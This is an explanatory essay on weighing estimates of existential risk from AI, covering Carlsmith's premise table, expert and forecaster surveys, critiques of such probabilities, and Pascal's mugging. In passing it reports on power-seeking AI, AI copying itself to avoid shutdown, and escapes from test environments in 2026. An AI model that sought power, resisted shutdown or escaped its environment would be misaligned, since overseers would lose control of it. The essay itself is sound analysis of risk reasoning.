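Ord and colleagues distinguish three ways an argument can go wrong. The background theory may be false. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody knew about the heat from radioactive decay. The model may leave something out even though the theory is right. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had neglected a reaction involving lithium-7. Or someone may miscalculate. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program produced figures in imperial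 units and another treated them as metric. An argument with a 99% chance of an adequate theory, a 95% chance of an adequate model given that theory, and a 99% chance of correct arithmetic has about a 93% chance of avoiding all three kinds of error.

Data on how often scientific arguments fail are hard to find, so Ord and colleagues collect rough substitutes. Journals in a large medical database retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff gave the wrong dose roughly 1% to 2% of the time when giving drugs. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Many such errors would not overturn a paper's conclusion, so these figures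 don't translate directly into the probability that an argument is flawed, but they make a one-in-a-billion chance of error unbelievable.

### The particle collider

The test case was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator that CERN was about to start near Geneva. Some people feared that its collisions could create a black hole or a form of matter that would consume the Earth, and a few went to court over it. The main argument that it was safe was that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars.

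Physicists had already used this argument for an earlier American accelerator, the RHIC. Dar, De Rujula and colleagues calculated in 1999 that its risk was below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues point out that the calculation took about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere, far larger than the calculated risk. In 2005, when the accelerator had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in the argument. The Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to notice if it had been destroyed.

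Ord and colleagues assessed the new collider by starting from the number of expected deaths that society might accept. With 6.5 billion people then on Earth, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths would require the risk of a disaster that killed everyone to stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume that without further argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be the last word.

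The weak point is that last percentage, which nobody knows how to estimate. A physicist could say that a gap in a safety proof is no reason to expect a disaster, put the risk given a flaw at one in a million, and easily meet the limit. The history of the RHIC gives this view some support. When Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument, the estimated risk fell to under one in a trillion per year. A listener who applies the formula to a reassurance should therefore ask whether anything apart from the failed argument points to danger. Ord and colleagues reply similarly to the complaint that their method would forbid dropping a pencil. They argue that no plausible mechanism connects dropping a pencil with the end of the world, so *not* dropping it is just as likely to cause it.

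The best protection against a flawed argument is a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. In 2008 the physicists Giddings and Mangano argued that any black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider would evaporate, that any that didn't would lose their electric charge too slowly to be dangerous on Earth but not elsewhere, and that the survival of old stars shows that stable black holes are harmless. If three independent arguments each had a 1% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million.

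Reassurances about AI can't draw on evidence like the cosmic rays, because nature hasn't produced superintelligences for anyone to observe. A listener might think there is an 80% chance that Pinker is right and there is no risk, and a 20% chance that he is wrong and the risk is 10%. The total risk is then 2%, and under Price's rule the listener must not ignore it if the possible loss is large enough.

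### Long chains of premises

The argument for AI catastrophe has several steps, and a listener may want a single probability for the whole argument. Carlsmith made the best-known attempt to estimate one in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), while working at the funder Open Philanthropy. He divided the argument into six premises about the years up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

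| Premise | Probability, given those above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI systems that plan strategically and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
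| Some systems do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

When each step in a story seems likely, a listener can easily forget how many steps have to happen for the whole story to come true. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps corrects this common mistake, but people who multiply make other mistakes.

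Davila Montenegro warned against multiplying guesses about steps that tend to hold or fail together. Carlsmith's method allows for this in principle, because each figure assumes the earlier premises are true, but he admits that people find it hard to imagine those premises being true. If a reader still has today's world in mind and gives the fourth premise 30% and the fifth 15%, the total falls to 0.9%. The same difficulty can also make an estimate too high. If AI did a trillion dollars of damage, governments might ban the systems responsible, which would make the next step less likely than it seems today.

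The estimate also depends on how many steps the argument is divided into. People are generally reluctant to call anything more than 90% likely, and ten steps at 90% each give a combined probability of 35%, while twenty give 12%. So a critic could make almost any forecast look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. Carlsmith checked his result with a three-premise version and again got about 5%, though he concedes that by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

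Leaving out other routes to the same outcome always makes the total too low. For example, researchers might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without the strong incentives of the second premise. Carlsmith's product is only the first term of Ord's formula. If there is a 1.5% chance that at least one premise is false and catastrophe happens anyway, the total rises from 5.1% to about 6.6%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two. He excludes other kinds of AI disaster, such as one in which AI gives power to the wrong people.

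He warns readers not to rely on the number. His lowest and highest plausible inputs gave answers from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. A reader in late 2026 who takes the first two premises as settled gets 9.9% from his other figures, but those would also need revising, because he chose them when developers seemed to have decades to solve the problem. The breakdown is more useful than the total for locating a disagreement. Two people whose totals differ tenfold may find that most of the difference comes from the third premise, and can then argue about that premise.

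### The most alarming of many estimates

Carlsmith's estimate is one of many, and most listeners hear only the ones that spread. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, explain why this misleads people even when every estimator is honest. For example, an analyst might estimate the value of three investments that are all worth nothing, with estimates that are too high as often as too low and a typical error of 1. A buyer who always picks the investment with the highest estimate will be disappointed by 0.85 on average, because the highest estimate is usually one that is too high.

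The same thing happens with warnings. Suppose ten researchers independently estimate a risk that is really 5%, and their errors have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 9.6%, and with a hundred researchers it will average about 12.5%. The lowest of the ten will average only 0.4%, so a sceptic who quotes that one will understate the risk.

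Harford (2026) observes in *The problem with P(doom)* that people often make predictions to get attention. This adds to the problem, because frightening numbers get more attention. Irving's 50% is the easiest to remember of the figures mentioned so far, which is reason enough to think it is probably too high. It may still be the best informed, and part of the gap between it and the others exists because the figures don't all describe the same event by the same date. Allowing for the curse also doesn't help if everybody shares a bias, since the highest, lowest and average estimates would then all be wrong in the same direction.

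Smith and Winkler's remedy, "disciplined skepticism", is to move each estimate towards the average for its kind, and to move unreliable estimates further. Suppose a donor is choosing among dangers that have an average risk of 5%. One is estimated at 10%, with errors about as large as the real differences between dangers, so the donor should move the estimate halfway to the average, to 7.5%. Another is estimated at 13%, but with errors twice as large, so the estimate should keep only a fifth of its distance from the average. That lowers it to 6.6%, which ranks the second danger below the first.

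A post on Columbia University's statistics blog, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), recalls that another paper made much the same analysis a year later and received three citations in 20 years. Smith and Winkler also illustrate Ord's point about calculations, because Smith and Winkler (2007) had to correct an error in their simulation. The correction didn't change their general finding that the disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart.

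### A mathematician reads the arguments

Timothy Gowers, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal, is about as capable a non-expert as anyone could find. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) describes beginning to study the question this year. He had avoided it partly because he feared being convinced. He wondered how he could face his small grandson if he thought AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years and wasn't making a big effort to prevent it. This kind of fear creates a bias towards disbelief that is unrelated to money.

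Gowers sorts arguments into layers. The first consists of objections that occur to people as soon as they hear the claim, the second of the usual answers, the third of replies to those answers, and so on. In January 2025 he spent three hours discussing the danger of AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky. His main objection was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. He now places the objections he raised then in the first layer. An obvious answer to his main objection is that a chess program pursues checkmate relentlessly whether or not it wants anything.

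Alexander got lost in layers like these, but Gowers uses them differently. He asks whether an objection already has a well-known answer, without assuming that the latest reply is true. If it has one, anyone who repeats the objection should respond to that answer. A careful non-expert can check this, and can also check whether a conclusion follows from its premises. That was enough to show Gowers that his old reasons for not worrying were inadequate, but not how worried to be. He says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position. One of his main sources was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which he read within 24 hours. Alexander's experience suggests following it with the best book on the other side.

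Mathematicians have their own evidence for one step of the argument, the speed of AI's development. In September, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, wrote to its president about existential risk from AI. Green (2026) says in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* that mathematicians can see this speed for themselves, without relying on the companies. The organisers excluded Terence Tao, who supports the letter, because he had worked with the AI industry. The mathematicians' testimony about speed is therefore close to independent and deserves real weight. As with Hinton's prize, their expertise counts for much less on the later steps of the argument.

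Gowers agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because the stakes are high and he doesn't know how worried he ought to be. He notes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million. The multiplication is easy to check, but no one has shown that mathematicians can achieve that reduction.

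## What surveys and forecasts can tell you

A listener as unsure as Gowers can ask what many informed people think, and so rely less on one writer's reasoning. Researchers have surveyed AI specialists and paid smaller groups to argue for months and then make forecasts. The resulting estimates of the danger range from about one in a thousand to more than one in ten.

### The survey of AI researchers

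Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run a large survey of AI researchers four times since 2016. In the 2024 round, 1,580 people who had presented papers at major AI conferences replied. The survey asked how likely AI was to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Alexander cited this survey against the idea of a corporate plot, because over half the respondents said at least 10%. He adds that 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. The question also covers a future in which everyone survives but machines permanently run the world, so a researcher who answers 10% may think extinction much less likely than that.

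The people who reply to a survey may differ from those who don't. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 round might have an alarmist bias. Grace wrote to around 20,000 researchers for that round, and about 15% took part. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Paul Christiano considered what would happen if worried researchers were three times as likely to answer. In a field of 1,000 researchers, 250 might put the risk at 10% or more. If 30% of those 250 reply and 10% of the other 750 do, the survey receives 75 answers from each group. Half the respondents are then worried, although only a quarter of the field is, and the overall response rate is 15%, as in 2023.

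In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace gives good reasons to think the real bias is smaller. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Only about 10% of respondents said the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them. Those who had thought about it little or not at all gave a median (middle) answer of 5%, the same as everyone else. So activists didn't produce the result, but part of the evidence comes from people who had at most discussed the question a few times. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) likewise reports that many skilled machine-learning researchers have had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts.

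Small changes in wording also affect the answers. In 2023 Grace randomly assigned respondents different versions of a question. The median probability was 5% for AI causing extinction or disempowerment by any route, and 10% for people's inability to control AI causing it. The second event is only one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more probable. Respondents were even less consistent about dates. In a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues note that the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. They explain the gap by saying that the second also requires economic deployment, but Grace had told respondents to consider only whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

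The choice of respondents can change the answer even more than the wording of the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event at Harvard, people who had chosen to attend gave a median answer of around 50% to nearly the same question.

Grace says researchers' guesses matter because people used to assert that nobody who works in AI is worried, which would have been strongly reassuring if true. The survey refutes that assertion whether the right figure is 2% or 20%. Grace doesn't claim that researchers can forecast reliably. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That is a view about what to do, which a person could hold at almost any of these probabilities.

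### The tournament of 2022

If AI researchers know the subject but have no special skill at prediction, one remedy is to add skilled forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either specialists in dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurately predicting events up to about two years ahead.

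Participants made forecasts, explained them and tried to persuade one another, and the organisers paid those who did it well. Forecasts for distant dates such as 2100 can't be checked in time to pay the winners, so on those questions the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. This gives forecasters a reason to take the question seriously, but it rewards them for knowing what the others think, and the others may all be wrong.

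The median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The AI experts' median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The organisers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining alive.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion, neither the specialists nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views. Some participants blame the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies, and by then he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another wanted calls instead of comment threads. About half the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The specialists weren't a neutral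 sample either, since about 42% of them had been to a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Marshall's complaint about one small circle applies more to this "expert" median than to Grace's survey.

The organisers also surveyed the public. People who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", put the probability of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be weaker among tournament participants, most of whom already had views or were used to probabilities. That is likely, but a much weaker effect could still change an estimate of a small probability tenfold.

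### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both superforecasters and specialists had underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this only a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and specialists 8.6%. Across this and three other AI tests, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

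A listener could treat the two groups as rival guides to the speed of AI progress. The Olympiad result favours the specialists by 8.6 to 2.3, so a listener who had trusted both groups equally would raise their trust in the specialists from 50% to 79%. Like Pinker's wrong guess about arithmetic, the result is evidence about the speed of AI progress, not about extinction.

Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, the groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than if they had assumed that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their views on long-term risk. So their record gives a listener little reason to trust the more worried forecasters over the less worried ones, or the reverse. It doesn't show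 that both are equally right, since 38 questions over three years are a weak test of anyone's judgment about 2100.

### What the disagreement is about

In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and more time. Its report *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes how 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

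Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Doubt about the technology doesn't explain it either, because both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, and even the sceptics were fairly pessimistic. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would lead to extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing.

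The sceptics also distrusted arguments with many steps, and wanted to see dangerous behaviour happen. The participants looked for cruxes, which are questions with answers due by 2030 that would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. The escapes from test environments in summer 2026 are the sort of evidence the sceptics asked for, but these figures suggest that such incidents are unlikely to settle the disagreement.

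### The forecasts of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now questions a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 264 panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 twice, nine months apart, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap. Events seem to have changed the superforecasters' views more than the debates did. The two groups now agree more closely about how much AI will matter, but they may still disagree about how much harm it will do.

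For harm, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives answers from May and June 2026. The event was a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The median expert's probability depends heavily on how fast AI progresses up to 2030:

| Catastrophe happens by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
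| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

"Slow" progress here means that AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and "rapid" progress means that it matches or beats the best people at both mental and physical work by then. A listener who thinks the two are equally likely, and ignores anything in between, can average the 2% and 10% forecasts to get a risk of about 6% by 2100. These forecasts are more useful than a single figure because listeners can apply their own view of how fast AI will progress. But they don't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk from 10% to 2%, because a world where progress happens to be slow may differ in other ways from one where governments force it to be slow.

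The superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts about smaller disasters. They gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, while the experts gave 62%. Amodei's botnet would meet that threshold at the upper end of his estimate.

### Whether such numbers should guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not rely on any of these estimates of extinction risk. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to estimate a probability.

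Induction estimates a risk from how often similar events have happened. An insurer can price a driver's policy because many similar drivers have had accidents, but nothing similar enough to human extinction caused by AI has ever happened. People who reason this way about AI therefore have to pick an analogy, and the analogy largely determines the answer. In the 2023 project, the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the arrival of humans, which led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents.

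Deduction works from a theory. An astronomer who knows an asteroid's orbit can calculate the chance that it will strike the Earth, even though that asteroid has never struck anything. Nobody has such a theory of AI catastrophe. Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of six premises, but every probability in the table is his own judgment, so the product is a judgment too.

That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as guesses that look more precise than they are. A forecaster's record might justify trusting a guess, but they argue that records can't establish skill with very rare events. A common scoring method counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, squares the difference from the forecast, and averages the results. Suppose 100 unrelated disasters each have a one-in-10,000 chance, and a forecaster gives every one of them 1%. There is a 99% chance that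 none happens. The forecaster's average penalty would then be 0.0001, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time, so they would look almost perfect despite exaggerating the risk a hundredfold. The same method can hide underestimates. If the true chance were 1% and the forecaster said 0.01%, there would still be a 37% chance that none of the 100 disasters happened.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a democratic state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on a belief that reasonable people can reject. They recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. This is a strong objection to a burdensome law justified by one expert's estimate of a 10% risk. It is weaker against a donor, who restricts nobody and doesn't need to convince the public. A government also can't avoid guessing by leaving the numbers out because,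 as AI Impacts points out, a decision to rush or regulate a technology already depends on guesses about its benefits and harms.

Ajeya Cotra, who works on AI risk and is far more worried than they are, concedes much of this. In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) compares science to a court that excludes rumours even when they are true. Such rules make science slow, but they let people with different starting beliefs agree on some facts. She suspects that governments that relaxed these rules would be more likely to ban vaccines than to pass well-made AI laws.

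She worries that scientific agreement about AI will come too late. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, and she reckons that scientists took about eighty more years to reach a consensus. She thinks similar caution about AI has "a serious chance of getting us killed". Her colleagues at METR found in a randomised trial that early-2025 AI tools seemed to slow experienced programmers down. When they tried to repeat the trial with later tools, participants dropped out or changed which tasks they worked on, because they didn't want to risk having to work without AI. She hopes that experiments, incidents and successful predictions can produce enough agreement to justify serious technical standards in time, without governments having to act on speculation, but she gives no probability that they will.

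In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Narayanan, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence, and they expect people and organisations to determine how quickly AI's effects are felt. They want institutional reform and more attention to society's resilience, which a government can pursue without first agreeing on a probability of extinction. Cotra could support much of that programme, though she has more reason to fear that it will come too late.

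### Using estimates that conflict

A number is of little use without the question it answers. The sceptics who gave 0.12% for existential catastrophe gave 1% when the question was whether more than 60% of people would die within five years, at some point before 2100. Even the institute once got this wrong. It had asked panellists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid, and it reported the average expert's answer, 23%, as though it were the probability of rapid progress. After a reader objected it changed the wording, as a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* records. Someone certain that 23% of the panel would say so, and that the other 77% would disagree, could have given the same answer while thinking rapid progress very unlikely. The listener should therefore write down the event, the deadline, any conditions and who answered:

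| Who answered | Event caused by AI | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Worried group, 2023 | Extinction or a million-year collapse | 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptics, 2023 | Extinction or a million-year collapse | 2100 | 0.12% |

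The next step is to keep a range of estimates, and to leave one out only for a reason that would apply whether it was high or low. The Harvard audience's 50% can be left out because people chose to attend. The 20% and the 0.12% should both stay, even though the organisers picked the two groups because they disagreed. The gap between them shows how far apart informed people can remain after weeks of discussion, but not how many people hold each view.

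Pooling forecasts helps when people make different mistakes that partly cancel, and the median forecast in the 2022 tournament was clearly more accurate on the 38 questions than a typical participant. But the result of averaging these two groups' forecasts depends on the formula. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while the geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 1.5%. Hardly anyone in either group believes either figure. With the earlier break-even point of 5%, the listener would act on the ordinary average but not on the geometric mean.

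It is better to test each measure at both ends of the range. On the earlier scale, where the catastrophe is a loss of 100, a fully effective measure that involves a loss of 0.1 is worth taking even at the sceptics' 0.12%, so nobody needs to settle the dispute first. A measure that involves a loss of 5 is worth taking at 20% but not at 0.12%, so the listener needs either better evidence or a rule for choosing under ambiguity. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to decide in advance which observations would make them revise their plans. One of their examples is AI systems automating more than half of AI research, which would count against planning on slow progress.

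## Testing whether the claim is a Pascal's mugging

A listener who can't decide between 20% and 0.12% may base the decision on the stakes alone. If extinction counts as bad enough, even 0.12% would justify almost any protective measure, and so would a probability a million times smaller. Critics call this reasoning a Pascal's mugging, in which an enormous promised or threatened outcome dominates a decision despite its tiny probability. Some arguments about AI fit that description, but people also apply the term to warnings about outcomes that are not improbable.

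### The original case

Eliezer Yudkowsky described the case in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill 3^^^^3 people if he doesn't get it. The arrows are shorthand for huge numbers. 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. 3^^^^3 is far larger.

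Yudkowsky worried about an AI that gives simple hypotheses a higher probability than complicated ones. The stranger's story is complicated, so its probability would be tiny. But adding a few symbols to the story can increase the number of victims far more than it lowers the probability. Even if the probability were a decimal point followed by enough zeros to fill the Bible and then a 1, multiplying it by 3^^^^3 would still give roughly 3^^^^3. A person would laugh and keep the five dollars, but a program that followed the calculation would pay. Yudkowsky wrote that he had no satisfactory solution.

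In Bostrom's (2009) version, *Pascal's mugging*, Pascal always chooses the option with the highest expected value. He sets no limit on how good an outcome can be, and he values 2,000 happy days twice as much as 1,000. His wallet is worth one happy day to him. An unarmed mugger claims to have magical powers, and Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has them and will keep any promise he makes at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for the wallet. Multiplying that by the probability gives an expected gain of 100 happy days for the loss of one, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

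The mugger's trick is to ask for a probability before he names the reward. When he earlier offers 2,000 times the contents of the wallet, Pascal refuses because he doubts that the man has that much money. Pascal lowers the probability as the promise grows. The mugger prevents this by making him name a probability for *any* promise, however extravagant. Some promise will then always be large enough to outweigh the low probability.

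### Ways to refuse, and what they cost

Pascal could put a ceiling on value. If no amount of happiness is worth more than a million days to him, the mugger's offer is worth at most one ten-billionth of a day, and he keeps his wallet. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show what else he would have to accept. Suppose ten billion happy years would take him very close to the ceiling, and a coin decides between two outcomes:

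| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Option A** | 10 billion happy years | an hour of misery |
| **Option B** | 10^80 happy years | an hour and one second of misery |

The extra years in option B are worth almost nothing near the ceiling, so he should choose A to avoid one second of misery. A ceiling also makes the value of helping people depend on how well strangers' lives are going elsewhere. If enough good lives in remote galaxies had already brought the world close to its ceiling, rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty would hardly matter. For warnings of disaster, the listener would need a limit on how bad things can get. Beckstead and Thomas find that even harder to believe, since each additional year of suffering doesn't seem less bad than the last.

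Another remedy is to lower the probability as the stakes rise. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a version now called the leverage penalty. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging*, the chance that someone has the power to affect 10^n people is roughly 1 in 10^n. A mugger who threatens a thousand times as many people is then a thousand times less believable, so he gains nothing by naming a bigger number. This is sensible for ordinary numbers. Only one of the world's eight billion people is the American president, and the news easily provides enough evidence to overcome those odds. But no evidence a human could take in would overcome odds of 3^^^^3 to one, so a listener who used the penalty would still disbelieve a mugger who threatened that many people, even if he performed miracles for a week.

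Lowering the probability of a promise as the promised reward grows can also look like an excuse. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) includes a dialogue in which Pascal gives a formula under which the expected reward never exceeds a millionth of a day, however many days the mugger promises. The mugger replies that his boss has arranged for other benefactors to silently make the same promise, and that their number doubles with each extra day promised. The total expected reward is then infinite, even after Pascal divides it by 1,000 quadrillion because the story is crazy. Pascal can change his formula so that the probability falls faster, but he has to admit that he is doing so only to keep his wallet.

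Hiller and Hasan instead consider what might happen if Pascal refuses, such as some other being rewarding him for refusing. That story is absurd too, but he has no reason to think it less likely than the mugger's, so the two possibilities cancel out. Hiller and Hasan also argue that the demand is evidence against the mugger, because someone with unlimited powers would have little need for Pascal's money. This means the likelihood ratio is below 1, so hearing the claim should lower Pascal's credence in it.

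However, the two stories cancel out only if they are almost equally probable. With 1,000 quadrillion days at stake, Pascal should still pay if the mugger's story is just over 1% more probable than its opposite. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post argues that it might be, because people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Hiller and Hasan's point about the wallet is a reason, probably a stronger one, to think the mugger's story is less probable than its opposite, but nobody can measure either effect to within 1%.

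The simplest remedy is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter of 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton revived it in 2019. According to Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism*, Monton argues that maximizing expected value works well only over a long run of bets, whereas a person lives once and will die before a one-in-a-quadrillion bet succeeds. This argument is strong for decisions about one's own life but weaker for moral decisions, because enormous numbers of people make those and, as Wilkinson replies, some of their long shots would succeed.

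Whether a risk falls below a threshold also depends on how someone describes it. In the Forum entry's example, an existential risk of 1 in 100 per century is the same as one of about 1 in 5.2 billion per minute. With a threshold of one in a million, a government would act on this risk if it assessed the danger by the century, but would never act if it assessed the danger by the minute.

Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only the most extreme outcomes of each option, up to a fixed total probability, except to break ties. That removes the worst problems that come from how outcomes are described, but the ranking of options still changes abruptly at the threshold. Creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold ranks no higher than creating one life with a probability just above it. The rule also still favors long shots above the threshold. With a threshold of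 1 in 100,000, it would require someone to give up any sure good for a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a sufficiently large one.

Finally, the listener can adopt a policy of never paying. The commenter who proposed this on Yudkowsky's post objected that otherwise "anyone can yank my chain just by making a few unfounded assertions". Bram Cohen, the creator of BitTorrent, likewise argues in *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety* that if people paid con artists who claimed to be aliens in need, the con artists would multiply until they had absorbed nearly everything the planet produced. Cohen would tell a claimant that he is willing in principle to help a real alien, and must therefore save his resources until somebody offers evidence of being one. This reply is clever because it gives the listener a high-stakes reason to refuse as well.

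A policy of refusing improbable claims to avoid attracting more of them works only where paying does attract more. Government funding for asteroid searches, for example, doesn't increase the number of asteroids. Applying the policy to every improbable warning would also mean rejecting a true one that couldn't be proved in time, so it is safest where the claimant could easily produce evidence but doesn't.

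### Why no rule escapes

Beckstead and Thomas prove that careless rules are not the only cause of these troubles. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more happy year. The devil offers to exchange it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then keeps offering exchanges that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each exchange looks worthwhile. The person accepts 50,000 of them and dies that night, holding a ticket that had less than one chance in 10^21 of providing 10^50,000 happy years.

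There are only three ways to respond. The first is to refuse one of the exchanges. A person who does this is timid, and believes that at some point no increase in the reward, however large, can make up for a tiny loss of probability. The second is to accept them all. A person who does this is a fanatic, and believes that any sure good is worse than some tiny probability of a sufficiently large good. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness. The third is to say that each ticket is better than the one before, but that the last is not better than the first. This requires giving up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

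The proof uses the same chain without the devil, starting from any sure good. It assumes that a big enough reward can always make up for a slight cut in probability. A finite number of slight cuts can reach any probability above zero. Each cut, combined with a big enough reward, is an improvement, so by transitivity the long shot at the end is better than the sure good.

Fanaticism has problems of its own. The St Petersburg gamble offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on forever. Its expected value is infinite, so a fanatic who had just played it would give up any winnings to play again. Beckstead and Thomas also imagine a civilisation that could build a utopia but spends nearly all its resources looking for a way to create infinite value. The search is hopeless, and the civilisation's members grow steadily more certain of this, but they continue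 because they are never completely certain.

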